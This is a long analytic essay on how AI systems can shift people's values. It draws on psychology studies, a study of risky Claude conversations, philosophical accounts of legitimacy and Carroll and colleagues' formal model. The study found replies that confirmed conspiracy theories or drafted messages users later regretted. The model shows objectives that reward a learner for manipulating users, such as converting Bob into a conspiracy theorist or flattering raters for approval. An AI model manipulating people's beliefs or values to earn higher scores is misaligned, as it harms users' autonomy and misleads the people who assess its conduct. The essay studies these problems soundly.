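Even when people know they have changed, they may be inclined to see the change as an improvement. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2018), in *Remembering moral and immoral actions in constructing the self*, asked people to recall three things they had done wrong and three they had done right in the past ten years. The 90 people in the analysis felt they had changed more since the wrong acts than since the right ones, by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was still about one point after the researchers allowed for how long ago each act was. The difference did not appear in another of the paper's studies, where people recalled what somebody else had done.

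Stanley and colleagues think people do this to keep a good opinion of themselves. Someone who remembers telling a lie can still think of themselves as honest if they believe they were a different sort of person then. But the result could also be explained by the fact that doing something wrong often does lead people to change, and that people know more about their own remorse than about anyone else's. Stanley and colleagues cite better evidence from an earlier experiment, in which some people were told to describe themselves favorably and others accurately. Those trying to be favorable were more likely to describe an inferior past self.

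This habit would make almost any change look good in retrospect. A woman who has become gentler can see her past self as callous, and a woman who has become tougher can see hers as naive. If a chatbot moved some people toward utilitarianism and others toward deontology, and they all approved of their change afterwards, their approval wouldn't show which group had improved.

Choosing something can also make a person like it more. In the classic experiments, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. Their rating of the chosen item tends to rise. Critics objected that the choice might only reveal a slight preference that the first ratings had missed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid this problem and concluded that choosing does change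 preferences. If Joan chooses to spend six weekends at an animal sanctuary, she may approve of the result partly because she chose it.

Other people's opinions of a change have a similar weakness. Psychologists have studied what people count as someone's "true self", the core that makes her who she is. Adults tend to believe that another person's true self is morally good, according to research that Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) summarize. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) reported that people were more likely to see a change as an expression of someone's true self if they thought the change was for the better.

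Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans. Participants imagined that someone unlike them in almost every way had changed. As before, they said that morally good changes reflected the person's true self more than bad ones. By a standard measure, whether the change was good or bad accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in their answers, about half as much as in the original experiment. Participants also saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes were authentic. This pattern accounted for 35% of the variation, compared with 4% in the original.

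Participants in these experiments judged changes in other people, so the results don't show directly how people judge changes in themselves. But they are a reason not to rely on outside observers to judge which changes are authentic. If Joan comes to care about animals and a friend says this is the real Joan, we mostly learn that the friend approves of caring about animals. An AI system that learned to recognize authentic change from such judgments would largely learn the judges' own moral views.

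### What Claude's users liked and regretted

People also rate their conversations with AI systems, which is a quick and common form of later endorsement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, might weaken people's control over their own beliefs, judgments and actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of risk:

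- The user could come away with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirmed a conspiracy theory.
- The user could hand over moral judgments, for example by asking whether a partner was abusive and accepting the verdict.
- The user could hand over actions that depend on her values, for example by sending a breakup message that the assistant had written.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

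The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't prove that people like having their judgment undermined, because a user who asked for a moral verdict and received a sensible one could fall into the second group, and that conversation may have deserved its good rating. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may want to defer. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

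The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those who appeared to have made judgments or taken actions at odds with their own values gave ratings well below average. But the second result is partly circular, because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly.

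In the main sample, some of the clearest regret came from people who had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. They said things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common (0.048%), and most of these users kept believing them. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them.

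In the same 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no sign that anyone had adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because a user would usually have been counted only if they recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who realized a month later that she had judged her sister too harshly would probably not return to the conversation to say so.

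Companies use ratings of this kind to train AI systems, so it matters whether this training encourages such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies by how well they match human preferences, using 360 prompts written to invite risky replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make risky ones much more or less common. That is better than one would expect from the users' ratings, but the scores gave little protection against risky replies.

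### What approval is worth

To see how much Joan's approval should count, suppose a learner doesn't know whether a change in her was legitimate or the result of manipulation. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval | legitimate) / P(approval | manipulated)

The odds are the probability that the change was legitimate divided by the probability that it was manipulated. The fraction on the right compares how often people approve of each kind of change.

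Suppose people endorse 90% of legitimate changes and 80% of manipulated ones (these numbers are invented). The fraction is then 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. If the learner started at 50%, Joan's approval would raise its probability that her change was legitimate to only about 53%. Approval is weak evidence here because it is nearly as common after manipulation as after legitimate change.

Approval can even be evidence of manipulation. If people endorsed 90% of legitimate changes and 95% of manipulated ones, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and approval would make legitimacy slightly less likely. This could happen if somebody chose a method of manipulation because it left people pleased with the result. The users who went on believing conspiracy theories rated those conversations highly, which suggests that this isn't far-fetched.

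The learner gets more evidence from disapproval than from approval. With the original numbers, people disapprove of 10% of legitimate changes and 20% of manipulated ones, so disapproval halves the odds that a change was legitimate (0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5). If the probability was 50% before, it drops to 33%. It would take about six independent approvals to outweigh one disapproval. Asking Joan six times wouldn't provide them, because whatever made her approve the first time would probably still be at work.

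But disapproval is also rare. Out of 100 legitimate changes and 100 manipulated ones, people would disapprove of only 30, and 20 of those would be manipulated. A learner that treated every change as legitimate until somebody disapproved would miss the other 80 manipulated changes. Disapproval also doesn't prove manipulation. If 90% of all changes were legitimate, a change that somebody disapproved of would still have an 82% chance of being legitimate.

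### When regret misleads

People often regret how things turned out, whatever they think of the way they changed. Many of the Claude users who regretted sending a message had damaged a relationship or been rejected. Some of these users might have been grateful for the same message if the recipient had replied warmly. A legitimate change can also have painful results. If Joan learned how farms treat animals and came to care about it, she might stop enjoying family dinners and wish she had never found out. Her regret wouldn't show that anybody had manipulated her.

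Other people can also cause regret. A woman who leaves a strict religious community may say a year later that leaving was a mistake. She may have come to this view through reflection, or she may have missed her family, who refused to speak to her until she said it.

People can also regret a change because their values have changed again. Suppose Joan gives up meat for a year, goes back to it, and now calls the vegetarian year a silly phase. In regretting the first change, she is also endorsing the second. If people tend to see their former selves as worse, her opinion now of the vegetarian year is no more reliable than her opinion during that year of her earlier meat-eating.

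Regret is better evidence when the person still has the attitude she objects to. The car salesman in Millgram's story still wanted the useless accessories, but he disowned the desire because he remembered how he had acquired it. He had no new preference that could have biased his objection. If Joan said that she still felt disgusted by meat but resented the doctored footage that caused it, a learner should give that more weight than a complaint about dull dinners.

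For the same reason, approval is stronger evidence when a person knows how the change came about. Suppose that people who learned the method still endorsed 90% of legitimate changes but only 40% of manipulated ones. Approval would then multiply the odds that a change was legitimate by 2.25 instead of 1.125. Researchers who run choice-blindness experiments could easily estimate the second percentage, because they already explain the trick at the end and could then ask each person which of the two answers she wanted to keep.

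This would be harder to do for changes outside the laboratory, because somebody has to know what caused a change before they can explain it to the person. When three chatbots that had been told not to promote any values all moved people's priorities toward achievement and power, even the researchers who ran the experiment could only guess why.

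## What makes a change of values legitimate?

Even if those researchers discovered why the three chatbots moved people toward achievement and power, they would still need a standard for judging whether that was a legitimate way to change someone's values. There are at least five candidates, and each has flaws.

### Daniel and Elsa

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Nora Ammann, 2023) illustrates the difference with two invented people who both come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert that a friend takes him to. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it, and she comes to love it too.

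Most people will feel that something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. Both now love jazz, which is harmless, so the problem must be how Elsa came to love it. This is why Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy. A person can acquire a bad value legitimately, just as a legitimate government can pass bad laws.

The example supports the second of three premises in Ammann's argument:

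1. People's values really do change, partly because they are often uncertain or unfinished.
2. Some of these changes are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can influence how people's values change, and are getting better at it.

Ammann concludes that designers must keep AI systems from causing illegitimate changes and from preventing legitimate ones, and calls this the value change problem.

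We would still want to know what was wrong with the cult even if we denied the first premise and said that people's deepest values stay fixed while their ideas about how to serve them change. Perhaps Daniel always valued beauty and has found another source of it, but Elsa could say the same kind of thing about her own change.

### Two dangers

A company that recommends videos can improve its predictions by learning more about its viewers or by making them easier to predict. Ammann worries that AI assistants will make people easier to predict without anybody intending it. If a company judged an assistant by how well it guessed what a person wanted for dinner, the assistant could score well by narrowing the person's tastes until they always wanted a burger and fries.

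If a system scores better when people change in some direction, it may push them that way whether or not the change is legitimate. The change need not make people more predictable. Many recommendation systems simply pick whatever a person is most likely to click on next, and seeing a lot of clickbait could make someone's later choices harder to predict.

The opposite danger is that a system prevents people from changing. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of what happens when people replace a rich value with an explicit measure. A school that judges students by grades pays less attention to curiosity, and then has trouble noticing the neglect. An AI system can make this worse by applying the measure more thoroughly than a person would. Someone reading job applications may realize halfway through that the company needs a different kind of employee. If a system has already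 filtered out everyone who didn't fit the original criteria, nobody is likely to realize this.

An assistant that chose Daniel's evenings by what he had enjoyed before would never have sent him to a second jazz concert. Ammann argues that people have a claim to shape their own lives, including by revising what they care about. People have also often been wrong about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. On this view, the assistant would wrong Daniel even though he would lose only a taste he never had. That seems right if a system routinely shuts off chances to change, but less so if Daniel merely misses one concert.

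### Better values

The simplest standard is that a change is legitimate if the new values are better. It works best where the old values were plainly bad. If a man raised to despise his neighbors stops despising them, few people will ask how it happened. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far an AI system may move people from the course they would have taken without it, but concede that the limit isn't enough when that course involves discrimination, addiction or violence.

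A button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful would give people better values, but nobody would have had any say in acquiring them. Ammann accepts that a concern for legitimacy would normally rule out pressing it. A defender of the simple standard can reply that it would be monstrous to let wars continue for the sake of procedure. If so, that is a reason to press the button even though doing so is illegitimate, much as one might break a promise to save a life.

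In practice, somebody also has to judge which values are better, and a learner that already knew this would have little need to learn anyone's values.

### Approval, before or after

A system could rely on the person's approval of the change instead of judging the values itself. This approval might come later, as with a gambler who resents his family for nagging him into quitting but thanks them afterwards. His thanks seem to count for something. But Elsa would also thank the cult, so later approval alone doesn't show that a change was legitimate.

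Kanwal and Tran include later endorsement among their conditions. Their rule limits how dissatisfied a person may be with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end:

dissatisfaction, judged by final preferences < permitted level

A system could meet this condition by changing the final preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat later endorsement as only one check among several, and also limit how much and how fast the system may shift preferences.

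Prior endorsement avoids Elsa's problem because the person judges the process before it can influence her judgment. If Joan signs up for an evening class knowing that the teacher will argue against factory farming, she can hardly complain that it changed her by a method she rejects. The standard also covers people who weren't asked but would have accepted the process.

But suppose a woman's religious community has taught her never to read its critics. She finds a critical pamphlet inside a library book, thinks about it for a year, and leaves the community. Her earlier self would have refused to read the pamphlet, yet her change of mind looks like a good example of careful thought. An eager recruit to Elsa's cult, though, might accept every part of the process, including the drugs, in advance.

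One reply is to ask what the earlier person would have accepted with better information. That helps with the recruit, who may not know what the drugs do, but less with the woman, who objected to the information itself, or with experiences that nobody can properly judge beforehand. A better reply is that prior acceptance matters most when somebody sets out to change a particular person. Whoever left the pamphlet wasn't trying to change this woman in particular. People can change legitimately without anyone's permission, but an AI system that set out to change her would need her permission.

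### Reasons and the ability to stop

Ammann's own standard is self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to her first few meetings, but after that the cult influenced her in ways designed to keep her from leaving.

Another useful condition is that the person responds to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), some philosophers define autonomy, or self-government, as the general capacity to respond to reasons. If jazz had nothing to offer, Daniel would probably have lost interest, but Elsa would still love it because the cult's methods didn't depend on the music being good.

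Such accounts need not make the autonomous person a cold calculator, as critics claim they do, because a feeling can also respond to reasons. If Joan's distress at an injured lamb would ease on learning that the lamb wasn't in pain, her distress is a response to something that matters. Doctored footage would cause the same distress whether or not any animal had suffered. Kanwal and Tran would rule out such footage for a related reason, since they forbid a system to increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. Their rule doesn't cover moral disagreements.

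A father's love for his newborn daughter is a harder case. He didn't arrive at it by weighing reasons, and he couldn't stop loving her if he tried. If he had to be able to reverse the change for it to be legitimate, one of the best things that ever happened to him would count as illegitimate. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman requires only that a person be able to alter the traits she feels alienated from, not every trait she has. The father doesn't want to stop loving his daughter, so his inability to stop doesn't count against him. An unwilling addict fails the requirement because he wants to escape his addiction and can't.

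### Learning where a value came from

Christman also has his own standard, based on a person's history. In his original version, quoted in Mele (1993), *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person was autonomous with respect to a desire if, while it was developing, she paid attention to its development and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection also had to be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that inhibit reflection.

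Christman later asked how a person would feel about a value now if she knew its whole history. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If learning this would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in question. But a person can dislike a value's history and still accept the value, as when someone thinks her parents were too strict but accepts the character their strictness gave her.

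Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the full conditions from Christman's 2009 book. In simpler terms, a person is autonomous with respect to a value if

- she is able to act on it and to reflect on it critically;
- she would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and knowing how she came to hold it; and
- nothing would distort that reflection.

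A person is alienated from a value if she feels constrained by it, as though by an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. Not being alienated from a value is a weaker requirement than approving of it, since she may have mixed feelings about the value without wanting to reject it. But it is more demanding in one respect, because she has to know where the value came from.

Quante thinks the standard is ambiguous. If mild unease counts as alienation, almost nobody will pass, but if only deep rejection counts, too many people will. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous unless there are specific grounds for doubt. That presumption seems sensible for most changes, but poor for changes that the AI learner itself caused, because its involvement is a ground for doubt.

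Another worry is that the reflection can be purely hypothetical. *The Politics of Persons*, a review of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that someone who has never questioned her way of life could count as fully autonomous. Relying on hypothetical reflection also lets other people decide what she would have concluded. An AI system could predict that Joan wouldn't mind how it had influenced her, and never tell her. If it can tell her and ask whether she minds, predicting her answer is a poor substitute.

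Even actual reflection can mislead. Christman gives the example of Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin but persuades himself that he feels only a friend's concern, because he is married and a Christian. Reflection can also change what it examines. If a woman tells her partner that she has been reconsidering their relationship, it may never be quite the same, even if she has decided to stay.

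The hardest case for Christman is a planted value that leads its holder to approve of how she acquired it. Suppose Joan learns that the footage was doctored, and says that a little trickery is justified because it spares so many animals. She isn't alienated from her concern, but the concern itself may be producing that answer. Christman excludes reflection under influences that guarantee a particular result, such as torture or an education that prevents people from raising questions. If a planted value counts as such an influence, it is hard to see why an ordinary one wouldn't, and then nobody could reflect properly on anything. If it doesn't count, a sufficiently thorough manipulator will be able to plant values that pass Christman's test.

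This looks less troubling if we separate causing a change from following it. Nobody should have shown Joan the doctored footage. But once she knows it was doctored, has checked the facts and still cares about animals, a learner that kept ordering lamb for her would be overruling her a second time. Ammann's standard is better for judging which changes a system may cause, and Christman's is better for deciding whether to follow a change that has already happened.

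### The trouble with ordinary upbringing

Nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach children to share long before they can assess the reasons for it, and most people take their religion, patriotism and ambition from the people around them. Some of those people have had selfish motives. Leaders have stirred up national pride to win wars, and employers benefit when workers treat a promotion as a measure of their worth. If values were legitimate only when a person chose them freely and for good reasons, hardly any would qualify, and the values she would use to judge the rest would fail too.

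Christman's standard handles this better than most, since it lets people accept a restrictive upbringing. But critics point out that it might also accept the values of a woman who was brought up to believe she should always obey men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* replies that a person's endorsement of her values doesn't count if she gives it under conditions that effectively prevent reflection, and that victims of severe oppression may not meet this requirement. The reply is reasonable, but someone else must again judge whether she can think for herself.

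Another response is to treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. Ammann allows for this, and describes a third jazz lover, Finley, whose video app kept recommending clips about jazz until Finley became obsessed. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz as Daniel did, and the app's owner cared mainly about profit. But nobody drugged Finley or stopped Finley from closing the app. Finley doesn't seem to belong in the same category as either Daniel or Elsa.

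The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. On this view, an ordinary upbringing can fall well short of the ideal and still be good enough. A learner would need a threshold, which could reasonably be stricter when more is at stake. Finley's change is probably legitimate enough for an assistant to buy concert tickets, but if the same app had turned Finley against a minority, the assistant should be much slower to act on that change.

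Even if legitimacy comes in degrees, changes can be hard to rank, because a change can do well in one respect and badly in another. One person may change her values after seeing accurate evidence in a place she isn't free to leave. Another may be free to leave, but change his values after hearing arguments from someone who hides their purpose. It isn't obvious which change is more legitimate, and a single score would obscure how the two defects were weighed.

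### Four cases

The table applies the five standards to four experiments described earlier: the California classes on eating meat, the mixed squads in the Norwegian army, the students who saw invented opinions in favor of torture, and the Hong Kong chatbot that hid its aim. "Not asked" means the researchers did not report collecting that information.

| Standard | Class on meat ethics | Mixed army squads | Conformity about torture | Covert chatbot |
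|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new values are better | Yes, if eating less factory-farmed meat is better | Yes, if equality is better | No, if torture is wrong | Only by luck |
| The later self approves | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| The earlier self would have accepted the process | Probably | Not asked | Probably not | Probably not |
| The person responded to reasons and could resist | Probably, but no group read a bad argument | Saw real evidence, but couldn't leave | Could disagree, but the evidence was false | Could disagree, but didn't know the aim |
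| Knowing the history wouldn't alienate the person | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Do the standards agree? | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | Mostly, against the change | Mostly, against the change |

The class on meat is the most legitimate of these cases. Students who take philosophy expect to meet arguments, and these students had time to argue back. According to UC Riverside (2020), Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose the subject partly because philosophers widely agree that the average North American would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. This agreement somewhat supports calling the new view better, though philosophers who write about meat may already have been unusually concerned about animals. Some students might also have been unhappy to learn that opinions varied with what teaching assistants had said about their own diets.

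The standards conflict over the army. Men who lived with women could see how well mixed teams worked, and many people would welcome the result. But these men couldn't leave or choose their squads, and neither could the men in all-male squads, whose views also changed. A standard based on the freedom to leave therefore counts against both arrangements, so the army can't use it to choose between them.

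Many students in the torture experiment would presumably have wanted their old answers back after learning that the four other people didn't exist. The same shift would be much easier to defend if the opinions had been real, even though it would have felt no different to the students.

Teng and colleagues had told the chatbot to push ratings toward the middle of the scale, so two people who disagreed about the same manager could have heard opposite arguments. Those arguments may have been good, but the side the chatbot took depended on the person's initial rating and not on what the manager had done, so any improvement in the person's views would have been an accident. The chatbot also ended each reply with a question to keep the conversation from stopping early.

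Someone could have told the participants about these instructions and asked which of their ratings they wanted to keep. Without asking, a change like this is very hard to detect. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues had a model classify conversations, with instructions to look for users who felt "talked into" a moral position and to count a value as distorted only if the user traced the problem to something the AI had said or done. That rule is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it would miss a participant in Hong Kong who never suspected the chatbot of having an aim.

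## What should a learner aim at when values change?

Suppose a learner could detect every change it caused in Joan, including the ones she never noticed. Its designers would still have to decide whether it should serve her judgment as it was at the start, as it is now, or as it will be later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this question mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume that the learner knows how a person would score every outcome in each state of mind she could reach, and how each of its own actions would change her state of mind. No real system knows anything like this, but the assumption strengthens their conclusions, because the difficulties they find would remain even if value learning worked perfectly.

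### A decision process in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a learner's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the action leads to a new state with a certain probability. ("Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.) A reward function scores each step. The learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

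For an assistant that does Joan's shopping, the state is what she has in her fridge, an action is an order, and the reward is how much she likes what she ends up eating. In the standard process, her likes never change. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds one ingredient, θ, which stands for the person's state of mind. The rule for what happens next becomes

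P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world and a is the action. An order of lentils changes what is in the fridge, and it may also change Joan.

Each θ has its own reward function, so Joan today scores a dinner differently than she would if she came to care about animals. If every version of her would choose the same policy, the learner can follow it. Otherwise, no policy is best until somebody decides which version's scores count. A designer could make θ part of the state so that the process looks standard again, but would still have to choose which θ's reward function to use at each step.

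θ covers anything in Joan that affects her scores, including her beliefs, her mood and how hungry she is. Carroll and colleagues don't think a change of belief or appetite should generally count as a change in what she wants. They include such things because existing methods of value learning can't reliably separate them from her values.

### How a learner scores higher by changing Bob

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system either shows him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

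| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories for three steps, he scores the first −100, because he still has his original values when he judges it. He scores the next two 100 each, for a total of 100. Doing nothing for three steps earns only 30, so the system scores higher by changing Bob. Over two steps, it would do nothing, since influencing him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. After the third step, the advantage of influencing him grows by 90 points with each further step.

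An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the change, which can be a side effect of something else the system does.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind, no chance events and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a learner that adds up scores in this way will cause the change, provided its horizon is long enough, because the higher scores eventually make up for any initial loss.

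The process gives Bob and his converted self no common scale for their scores. If Bob dreads years as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his −100 should be −10,000, but the converted Bob could inflate his scores just as easily to prevent a cure.

The problem remains even when both versions of a person agree. In another example, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 in her first state of mind, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in her second. Both versions would rather the learner left her alone, but it changes her anyway, because the second version gives influence 20 points and the first gives inaction only 5.

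### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including adding up scores as the person gives them. In the table, R(t, θ) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to step t, and Σ is the total over all steps. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_end at the end.

The last column is about Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't writing, although an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

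| Whose judgment counts | What the learner looks for | Does it convert Bob? | Does it make Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | Highest Σ R(t, θₜ) | Yes, over three or more steps | No |
| Final self | Highest Σ R(t, θ_end) | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial self | Highest Σ R(t, θ₀) | No | Yes |
| Natural-course self | Highest Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(t, θ) | No | Yes |
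| Privileged self | Highest Σ R(t, θ*) for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Present self, constrained | Highest Σ R(t, θₜ) among policies that leave the course of θ unchanged | No | No |
| Present self, myopic | Highest R(t, θₜ) at each step separately | No | Yes |
| Every reachable self | An efficient policy with Σ R(t, θ) no lower than under inaction, for every θ | No | No |

The present-self objective is the one that would lead a learner to convert Bob. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to pursuing this objective, since a click records what a user wants at that moment.

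In practice, relying on the final self means waiting for later endorsement. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the learner even more reason to change them. With a horizon of just one step, converting Bob already earns 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 10. The best policy for Derek keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, presumably so that his old ambition returns in time for him to look back with approval on his life as a poet.

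Training chatbots on human feedback resembles the final-self objective in one respect. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can earn a high score by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If a whole reply counts as one step, the training looks more like the myopic objective. Carroll and colleagues caution that all such comparisons with real training methods are heavily simplified.

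A person's initial values should sometimes take priority over their later ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for a burger, there is a good case for refusing. But always serving a person's initial values also produces lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the learner first measures his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will convert him again. Measuring his values again every month might not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

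A learner that serves only the initial self can still have a reason to change people, because achieving their ambitions may require becoming someone who doesn't share them. In Derek's example, the learner pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because the unhappy poet's scores don't count, even though he gives every step of his new life −10.

The natural-course objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the judgments a person would have reached without the learner. It allows only the growth that would have happened anyway, which makes it a poor rule for a tutor or a therapist. It also fails in Derek's case. Without the learner, he would have stayed an ambitious man who doesn't write, so the learner follows that man's judgments and makes him a poet.

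A designer could instead choose one state of mind as the correct one. The most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If the choice is right, so is the objective. But somebody has to make that choice, and the learner may still push the person away from the chosen state of mind, as it does if the designer chooses Derek's ambition.

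The constrained objective forbids influence, so the best policy in Bob's and Derek's cases is inaction. The constraint may also forbid too much. If θ includes beliefs, an assistant couldn't show Joan the farm inspection report that would change her lunch order, even though the report is true and she would want to see it.

The last objective in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence that no version of the person objects to. Each version compares a policy with inaction, and one objection rules the policy out. From the remaining policies, the learner picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. The proposal generalizes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires that the person judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

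This objective works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the learner may encourage either career. For Bob and Derek, at least one version objects to each option except inaction. Kanwal and Tran conclude that the objective would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. The reason is disagreement between the versions. Kanwal and Tran instead attribute the problem to inaction always passing the test, but it passes in Taylor's case too, and the learner still rejects it as inefficient.

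The objective also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist. Conspiracy-theorist Bob counts as reachable because the system could create him. If natural Bob asked for help checking his sources, conspiracy-theorist Bob could block it, even though nobody has converted him. The designer could solve this problem by excluding versions that only manipulation could produce, but would then need a separate way to recognize manipulation.

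### Planning further ahead, or less far

A short planning horizon can prevent some influence, including Bob's conversion, which the system achieves only over three steps or more. A learner that plans two steps ahead can't carry out a ten-step scheme, and it won't accept an early loss for a gain beyond its horizon.

But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A learner that plans only one step ahead counts the click but not the lost trust, so it chooses clickbait. Planning further ahead would take the lost trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored it. Unfortunately, a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also find ways to make people addicted.

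Even for a single kind of influence, the right horizon can be hard to find. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third and one point less in each step after that.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from inaction | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | Inaction |
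| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | Inaction |

A designer who tested this learner at horizons of 5 and 16 steps would find no problem at either and could easily assume that the horizons in between were safe. Carroll and colleagues even construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction is best at every even one, though they don't expect it to arise in practice.

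It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a video site always recommends the next video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The site picks only one video at a time, but if the company keeps retraining the predictor on the sessions these recommendations produce, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up choosing as if it had planned the whole session.

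### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she values a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100, and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's, and only the story is different. Many people who object to converting Bob will think the trainer should, or at least may, nudge Diana. But any rule that chooses a policy from the scores and transitions alone must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who accepts such a rule must give up at least one of those judgments. The same problem could arise with Joan, because doctored footage and a visit to an animal sanctuary might change her scores in exactly the same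 way.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the process may not be enough to identify the right behavior, even if a right answer exists. They admit that this depends partly on what the process leaves out. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, whereas Diana is right about what exercise will do for her, so a designer could distinguish the two cases by adding a variable for how accurate a person's beliefs are. A variable for whether the person is free to turn the trainer off would also distinguish them.

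That seems the right response, but the designer still has to decide which facts about a change matter, a question philosophers try to answer with standards of legitimacy, and the learner then has to measure those facts. The process also has no direct way to record what a person thinks about a change from one θ to another, since its reward functions score actions and their results in the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the process to include such meta-preferences.

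For now, a learner probably shouldn't have one aim for everything. The trainer could reasonably give Diana's energized self more weight if she signed up to be nudged. A system that chooses what people read about politics would be much less justified in favoring one version of its readers over another. The cautious objectives suit it better, even if they often require it to do nothing.

### The course a person would have taken anyway

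The cautious objectives all need a baseline, because a learner can't tell whether it has influenced Joan unless it knows how her values would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy for this baseline, but they concede that such a policy is hard to define in practice.

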